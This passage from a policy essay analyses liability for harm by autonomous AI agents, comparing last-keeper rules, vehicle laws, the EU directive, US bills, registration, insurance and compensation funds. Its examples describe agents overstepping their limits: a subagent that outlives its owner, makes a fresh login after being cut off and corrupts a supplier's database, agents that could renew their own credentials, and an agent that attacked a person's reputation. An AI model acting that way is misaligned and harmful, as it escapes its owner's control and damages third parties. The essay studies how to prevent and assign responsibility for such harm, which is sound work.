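If she sold the business, a buyer who took over the accounts and passwords has power over the agent and becomes its keeper. She stays liable if the buyer took only the shelves and the name, since those give the buyer no power over the agent. If she died, the claim would presumably be against her estate. Her executor might be able to close the accounts, but he would first have to find out that they existed.

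An owner who knows she will remain liable as the last keeper has a reason to shut the agent down properly in March, before she hands in her keys. The rule still gives her that reason even though by June she may have lost her passwords and be unable to stop the agent, and making her liable then can't bring them back.

This answer works well for a solvent owner who plans ahead, but poorly for a shop that went bankrupt, and worse still for an owner who died without warning. The rule is also harsher for agents than for animals, because an escaped horse gets caught or dies, while an agent that can pay its own bills might do its damage twenty years later. It would be hard to justify making someone pay for that damage on the grounds that she once ran a coffee shop.

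In June, the host and the model provider can still stop the agent, but neither knows that the owner has gone, because the agent's accounts look like any other paying customer's while the prepaid credit lasts.

English law does not make someone an animal's keeper just because it is on their land. DWF's *bull v helps and helps* (2024) describes a case in which a woman was leading her horses through a paddock when one reared and kicked her. She said the defendants had frightened the horses with a small tractor. The court struck out her claim under the Animals Act because the defendants were not the horse's keepers, and she appealed. A host that rents out a computer is in a similar position to a landowner with someone else's animal on their land.

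Fagan reaches much the same result for cloud companies, but makes an exception for a host that can easily quarantine or eliminate a harmful agent. Taken literally, the exception could cover almost every host, since switching off a rented machine is easy. Finding the right machine is harder, so the exception makes most sense if it applies once the host knows which machine is causing the trouble.

Suppose the supplier notices the damage on Monday, after losing $20,000. It cancels the shop's login, but the subagent has already created a second one. The supplier gives the host the network address the subagent is using, and the host does nothing until Friday, by which time the loss has reached $100,000. The owner is the obvious party to pay for the first $20,000. The other $80,000 is mostly the host's doing, and there is a strong case for making the host pay it under ordinary fault liability.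 The same would be true of a model provider that ignored a clear warning, although there is no provider to warn if the agent runs on a downloaded model.

A host that steps in should not become the agent's new keeper by doing so. If isolating the machine made the host liable for everything the agent did, the host's safest course would be to avoid finding out what was running there. English law makes an exception for people who take in a stray animal to prevent damage, and a similar exception would be worth adopting for hosts.

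## Choosing a rule that names a responsible person in advance

The last-keeper rule identifies the operator after the harm, as whoever last had control. A legislature can instead settle who the operator is in advance, by forbidding a technology to run until a particular person or company has accepted responsibility for it and shown that they have the staff, money and technical means to prevent harm. Because control is then a condition of getting the role, the victim doesn't have to prove it afterwards. Lawmakers have tried this mainly with driverless cars, because traffic law relied so heavily on having a driver.

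### Britain's two licensed roles

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching it so they can step in immediately. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet that standard. The entity must be of good repute and good financial standing, and able to carry out its duties.

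Some of these cars have a "user-in-charge", a person inside who could take the controls. While the car drives itself, this person commits no offence if it runs a red light, but must take over when the car gives proper warning. A vehicle that travels without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. If a robotaxi breaks down on a level crossing, its operator has to deal with it. If a fleet regularly fails to notice cyclists, the self-driving entity has to fix the software. One company can be both the operator and the self-driving entity.

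Regulators can fine either company or withdraw its permission, but neither role determines who compensates an injured cyclist. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, so the cyclist doesn't have to find out whether a sensor, an update or the control room failed. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

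Separating the duty to prevent harm from the duty to pay for it would be valuable for AI agents too. A single operator is hard to identify partly because lawyers want one person who can do both. Britain makes companies that can prevent the harm responsible for doing so, and lets the victim claim from an insurer.

Much of the 2024 Act still depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. If a similar law covered purchasing agents, a firm selling a finished purchasing service could be its self-driving entity, and a shopkeeper who subscribed to it would be much like a passenger. The shop owner in the example assembled her own agent, so she would have to persuade a company to vouch for it or qualify herself. With only $5,000, she would probably fail the test of financial standing.

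### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany kept its rule that a vehicle's keeper is strictly liable. Since July 2021, the keeper of a driverless vehicle has also had to make sure that someone carries out the tasks of a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve manoeuvres that it proposes.

Suppose a parked lorry blocks the lane, and the vehicle can pass only by crossing a solid line. It stops and sends the supervisor the proposed manoeuvre and the data needed to judge it. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre if it is safe. The supervisor must also switch off the driving function when the vehicle signals the need, act on warnings about the vehicle's condition, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped itself.

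The law does not require the supervisor to watch the vehicle constantly. The vehicle has to detect when it reaches its limits and request help, so the supervisor handles a few difficult requests instead of thousands of easy ones. That should reduce approval fatigue, but it depends on the vehicle requesting help at the right moments, and Anthropic concedes that its coding agent may fail to do this.

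German law also limits each driverless vehicle to an area that the authorities have approved. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a list of the outside systems it may enter and what it may do in each. The shop's list might let the agent place orders with six suppliers but not change records at any supplier, and the suppliers' own software could enforce those limits.

The supervisor is liable for carelessness, which the victim normally has to prove, and the keeper must insure the supervisor as well as the vehicle. The keeper remains strictly liable, so the victim can still claim compensation from the keeper if the supervisor was careful.

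### California's person who engages the system

California's Vehicle Code has had a much simpler definition since 2012. The operator of an autonomous vehicle is the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is sitting there, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". This definition immediately identifies the shop owner as the operator, because she started the agent. It also covers whoever started MJ Rathbun, regardless of what they read afterwards.

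The definition is less clear when more than one party helps start a journey. A passenger who taps a button to begin a robotaxi ride arguably engages the technology, but the company decided to put the car on the road. Subagents raise the same problem. If the shop's agent hires another firm's negotiating agent, the shop owner and the other firm could each be said to have started the negotiating agent.

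Engaging a system also takes no particular skill or money. California therefore puts further duties on the manufacturer, which needs a permit and must show that it can pay $5 million in damages. Since July 2026, police have also been able to send the manufacturer a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law, so they can act even when there is no driver to ticket. If the rule covered only the person who engaged the system, preventing harm would fall mostly to someone who might be unable to do it.

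### When a driver becomes an assistant

A company that doesn't want the responsible role can change the job title of the people who perform it. *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, by Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, illustrates this with an imaginary shuttle. The shuttle follows a fixed path, so its driver only has to stop and go at traffic lights. If the driver mistakes a red light for green and hits someone, the driver is responsible, and the victim can also sue the employer.

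Koopman then changes the arrangement gradually. The driver moves to a remote control room with a video feed, and "stop" and "go" buttons replace the pedals. Software takes over most decisions, but the remote worker answers questions such as "Is this light green or red?" when the software is uncertain. The answer passes through a machine learning system, which almost always moves the shuttle when the worker presses "go".

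Finally, the company changes the worker's title to "remote assistant" and announces that its assistants give advice but do not directly drive. The technology is the same, but the company can now argue that no person was driving, so any accident must be due to a design defect. The victim then needs a product liability claim, which Koopman considers expensive and more likely to fail than a claim that a driver was careless.

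In January 2024 a Waymo robotaxi ran a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command. A moped rider lost control and fell, but no injuries were reported. Koopman argues that anyone whose advice is very likely to change a vehicle's behaviour in a way that affects safety is effectively a driver and should owe a duty of care to other road users.

This argument against the company is convincing. The case for putting much of the blame on the worker is weaker, because a person who joins a difficult situation halfway through may have only seconds to act and a poor view. It is sensible to treat the worker's answer as the company's act, whatever the worker's job title. Germany's definition helps because it depends on what the supervisor can do to the vehicle.

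Companies can use the same trick with AI agents. Suppose the shop's agent asks an employee whether it should "correct" the March prices, and the employee clicks yes without looking. The shop could describe the click as feedback to an autonomous system. But if the agent almost always acts on a yes, the employee has approved the change and the shop should answer for it. A rule that names a responsible person in advance has to define the role by these powers, or companies will appoint an operator who has the title but can't stop anything.

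### The rules that now reach AI agents

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that it acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else in the chain. The shop owner could say that no shopkeeper would have foreseen the damage, or that the model provider was mostly at fault. The supplier would still have to prove its case against her, and the law does not name one responsible person in advance.

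The European Union's new Product Liability Directive names the manufacturer as the responsible person, which for software means the developer. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the Union. If neither exists, liability can pass to the company that stores and ships the product. A distributor that won't identify its own supplier within a month can also be liable, so victims should nearly always have someone in the Union to sue.

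The directive also accounts for changes to software after sale. A manufacturer that still controls updates can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared later. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that whether a product is defective depends partly on its ability to keep learning or acquire new features. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer.

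The directive might apply to the shop owner, because its definition of a manufacturer includes somebody who makes a product for their own use, and she built her agent from other firms' parts. A private customer whose family photographs the agent deleted could perhaps sue her. The supplier couldn't if it is a company, because only human beings can claim, and the directive doesn't cover its business data anyway. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes an agent program is not responsible under it for what other people's copies do.

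In the United States, the closest thing to a federal rule is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which is still a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its three House sponsors released an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the Targeted News Service reports that the draft text was released on 2 December. The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

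This draft comes closer than the European directive to covering the supplier's case. The supplier is a third party, and nobody intended the damage to its database, so it could pursue the model's developer even though the shop owner had put the agent together. Much would depend on what "unintended" means. If MJ Rathbun's operator ordered the attack on Scott Shambaugh, a developer could argue that the harm was intended, and Shambaugh could then pursue only the operator, whom he can't name. Developers would have a strong reason to search their customers' instructions for anything that looked like an order to cause harm.

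Other American proposals name different people. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a draft by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

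The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) found that few precedents show who must pay for harm by rogue agents or how careful companies have to be. A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November may set one. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the suit alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) still sees essential gaps in the law, especially for model developers.

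### Registration that lapses

None of these rules requires anybody to accept responsibility before an agent starts. In November 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposed a registration scheme that would. The scheme, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would tie each agent to an identified person or company. A machine-readable legal document would stay attached to the agent, and software would check the agent's actions against it as they happened.

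If the shop's document allowed the agent to place orders but not edit records, the supplier's computer could block the edit and log whose agent attempted it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* also argues that a deployer can be at fault even if nobody could predict the agent's particular mistake. Published incidents have shown that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and do things nobody can undo, so a deployer ought to know about this kind of harm. A responsible company director therefore couldn't authorise such an agent without limiting its authority and keeping a way to revoke it. The shop owner could meet that standard before launch.

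Credentials that expire cut off agents whose owners have gone. Suppose the shop's registration lasts 30 days and the owner last renews it on 15 March, shortly before she closes the shop, so it lapses on 14 April. The agent may have prepaid credit until August, but the supplier's system rejects it from mid-April, so the subagent that would have corrupted the database in June never gets in. This works even if the owner forgets about the agent, because the registration lapses unless she renews it.

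The renewal must require something the agent can't do, such as confirming on the owner's phone. Otherwise an agent with access to her email and passwords could renew itself for years. Subagents' credentials should expire no later than those of the agent that started them, since a subagent with a year-long credential could keep running after the owner decides to stop.

With daily renewal, a lost agent would lose its access almost at once, but the owner would soon write a script to confirm it for her. Monthly renewal, at two minutes a time, would take her 24 minutes a year, and she might actually do that herself. An automatic stop can also do harm, for example if a pharmacist is in hospital and the pharmacy's agent can no longer order insulin. A short grace period, in which the agent could complete existing orders but start nothing new, would help.

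An agent that runs a downloaded model on its owner's machine can keep running after its credential lapses, and the lapse only matters where somebody checks. The scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* would therefore protect a supplier that refuses unregistered agents much better than a volunteer who reads whatever arrives on a public website. The paper lists participants outside the framework among the scheme's limits, and leaves open who should govern the registry and how well the scheme would work in practice.

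### Five designs

A legislature that wants to name a responsible person in advance has several candidates. The table compares them by what the supplier, or someone in its position, would need.

| Design | Can the named person prevent the harm? | Can they pay? | Can the victim find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer strictly liable | Partly, by choosing the agent's logins and limits and whether to run it | Often not | Easily if the agent used her account, and perhaps never if it used a pseudonym |
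| Model provider liable | Partly, by training the model, but without seeing where customers use it | Usually, if it is a large company | Only if the victim knows which model the agent used |
| Joint liability with recourse | Yes, between them | Yes, if one of them can | Yes, if one of them is known |
| Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund | An insurer can through its conditions and prices, but a fund hardly can | Yes, up to a ceiling | Yes, through a policy record or by applying to the fund |
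| Registered operator | Yes, if a regulator checks its abilities | Yes, if it must prove this first | Yes, unless the agent is unregistered |

Holding the deployer strictly liable is the simplest rule and the closest to the law on cars. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls it a live legal question and warns that without some way to manage and insure the exposure, it would discourage people from using agents at all. Some discouragement is desirable, because it keeps owners from running agents that do more harm than good. But the shop owner may give up a useful agent out of fear unless she can turn an uncertain loss of $100,000 into a predictable cost. The rule therefore needs insurance, especially when the deployer is too poor to be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit.

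**Model provider liable.** Model legislation by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, goes furthest in making the model provider liable. A developer that publishes a model would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use or version of it. The bill exempts deployers, hosts and end users, and voids contracts that require others to reimburse a frontier developer. What happened to the supplier's database is far from catastrophic, which leaves open whether a similar rule would suit everyday harm.

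Holding the provider responsible would suit harm that comes from the model's general behaviour, such as a tendency to edit records without asking. It works badly for harm that comes from the shop owner's choice of login, which the provider can't see and so can't price. Providers of rented models could plausibly learn to demand narrower permissions, as insurers demand door locks. But the ban on reimbursement would make those demands harder to enforce, because while it protects a shopkeeper from unfair standard terms, it also stops the provider from recovering money from a customer who ignored a clear warning. A developer that publishes its model can't set conditions on each use.

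**Joint liability with recourse.** A Future of Life Institute bill on product liability would treat frontier developers as manufacturers unless a third party had substantially altered the model. It would also let courts hold several companies in the chain liable for the whole loss. The European Parliament's 2020 draft did much the same for operators.

Dividing the bill between the defendants can leave one of them paying far more than its share. Suppose a court assigns 90% of the responsibility for a supplier's $100,000 loss to the shop owner, who has only $5,000, and 10% to the provider. The provider pays the supplier in full, recovers $5,000 from the shop owner and bears the remaining $95,000, although its share was $10,000. If the provider didn't cover the missing $85,000, the supplier would have to bear it. The result looks unfair to the provider, but it chose to do business with the shop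 owner and could have required her to take out insurance first. The argument for making the provider pay is weaker if the supplier was also careless, for example by issuing a login that could change records, and the supplier's claim should then be reduced accordingly.

Relying on recourse can also mean that the weaker party has to pay the victim first. Under the Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill that has not become law, both developers and deployers can be liable. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's note, explains that a deployer may be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and can then seek to recover the developer's share. This gives the victim someone to sue, but it could leave a shopkeeper trying to collect money from a bankrupt company or one on another continent.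 The arrangement therefore suits large deployers, who can check their suppliers, much better than small ones.

**Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund.** The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies thought compulsory insurance became more suitable as the harm that might occur grew more frequent or severe, and as operators became less likely to be able to pay for it. It recommended funds for victims who were entitled to damages but couldn't collect them. European Union countries already combine the two for motor vehicles. They require drivers to have insurance, and each must have a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and unidentified vehicles.

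Insurance can restore a poor owner's incentive to prevent harm. If the shop's agent causes $1,000 of expected harm a year and 30% of each premium covers the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is about $1,430. An expiry date and spending cap that halved the risk would cut it by about $715. The owner would then pay the host $50 for them, even if she had only $5,000 to lose in court. Buiten and colleagues worry that insurance weakens the incentive to prevent harm, so their worry is strongest when every customer pays the same price. An insurer can also easily check the precautions that matter here, since what a login allows is easier to see than how someone drives.

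However, the insurer's costs can lead an owner to switch off an agent that is worth running. An agent that earns $700 a year and causes $500 of expected harm after a $50 precaution produces a net benefit of $150, but a premium of about $715 would exceed its earnings.

A bigger danger is that agents may all fail at once. Car accidents are mostly independent, so premiums from many drivers can pay for a few crashes. If 5,000 shops use the same model and a faulty update makes all their agents corrupt a supplier's records, the claims come to $500 million, while a year's premiums bring in about $7 million. Insurers can cap payouts and buy insurance of their own, but they would have to raise premiums to pay for it. They could also recover the money from the provider that sent out the update, which would give the provider a reason to test it on a few customers first. Insurance therefore works better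 alongside recourse against the provider than as a replacement for it.

A fund is the only design in the table that pays a victim who never learns whose agent did the damage. If untraced and uninsured agents did $5 million of harm a year and 100,000 insured owners shared the cost, each would pay $50. This is unfair to them because the owners who hide pay nothing, but drivers have accepted the same arrangement for decades because the alternative is to leave the injured person with nothing. A fund for AI agents should still try to trace the deployer after it has paid. It would also need to cover the right kinds of harm, since a fund for lost data would not have compensated Scott Shambaugh for the damage to his reputation.

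The **registered operator** design borrows most from Britain. Before an agent above a certain level of risk could enter other firms' systems, an operator would have to register, show that it could stop the agent and its subagents, and provide insurance or capital. The operator could be the deployer, the company selling the agent service, or a specialist that supervises agents for small businesses. It would be strictly liable for harm the agent caused while the registration lasted, and for later harm the agent had set in motion before the registration ended.

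Operators who want to hide can still evade the register by having their agents pose as people. But an unregistered agent could do much less if suppliers, banks and platforms refused to deal with it, and the compensation fund can cover part of the harm it still causes. Similarly, some cars have no number plates, but the police can stop them on sight, and few people think this evasion is a reason to abolish plates. AI agents are harder to recognise than cars, so the effect of refusing unregistered agents depends on how well suppliers, banks and platforms can identify them.

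Registration could also produce operators in name only. A company might register a subsidiary with one employee and no access to the agent, which would repeat Koopman's problem with assistants. A regulator would have to test the operator's power over the agent, for example by ordering the operator without warning to stop the agent and its subagents, and timing the response. Small users would reasonably complain about the cost for many agents. An agent that summarises its owner's email or compares coffee prices on public websites shouldn't need a licence. The threshold should depend on what the agent can do to outsiders, such as changing their records or spending more than a set amount.

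For agents above that threshold, the best rule combines several of these designs: a registered operator who is strictly liable, an insurer who pays the victim first, recourse against whoever could have prevented the harm more cheaply, and a fund for harm caused by agents that nobody can trace. For agents below it, the deployer is the obvious person to name, because she is already involved and the possible loss is small.

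Under that rule, the shop owner could keep her agent without a licence if she gave it a login that only places orders and a low spending limit. To let it edit suppliers' records, she would need to qualify as its operator or subscribe to a company that did. The supplier would read the operator's name from the agent's credential and send the insurer a claim for $100,000. The insurer would have to work out whether the login, the model or the host had failed, and it would have the logs, lawyers and money to do so.
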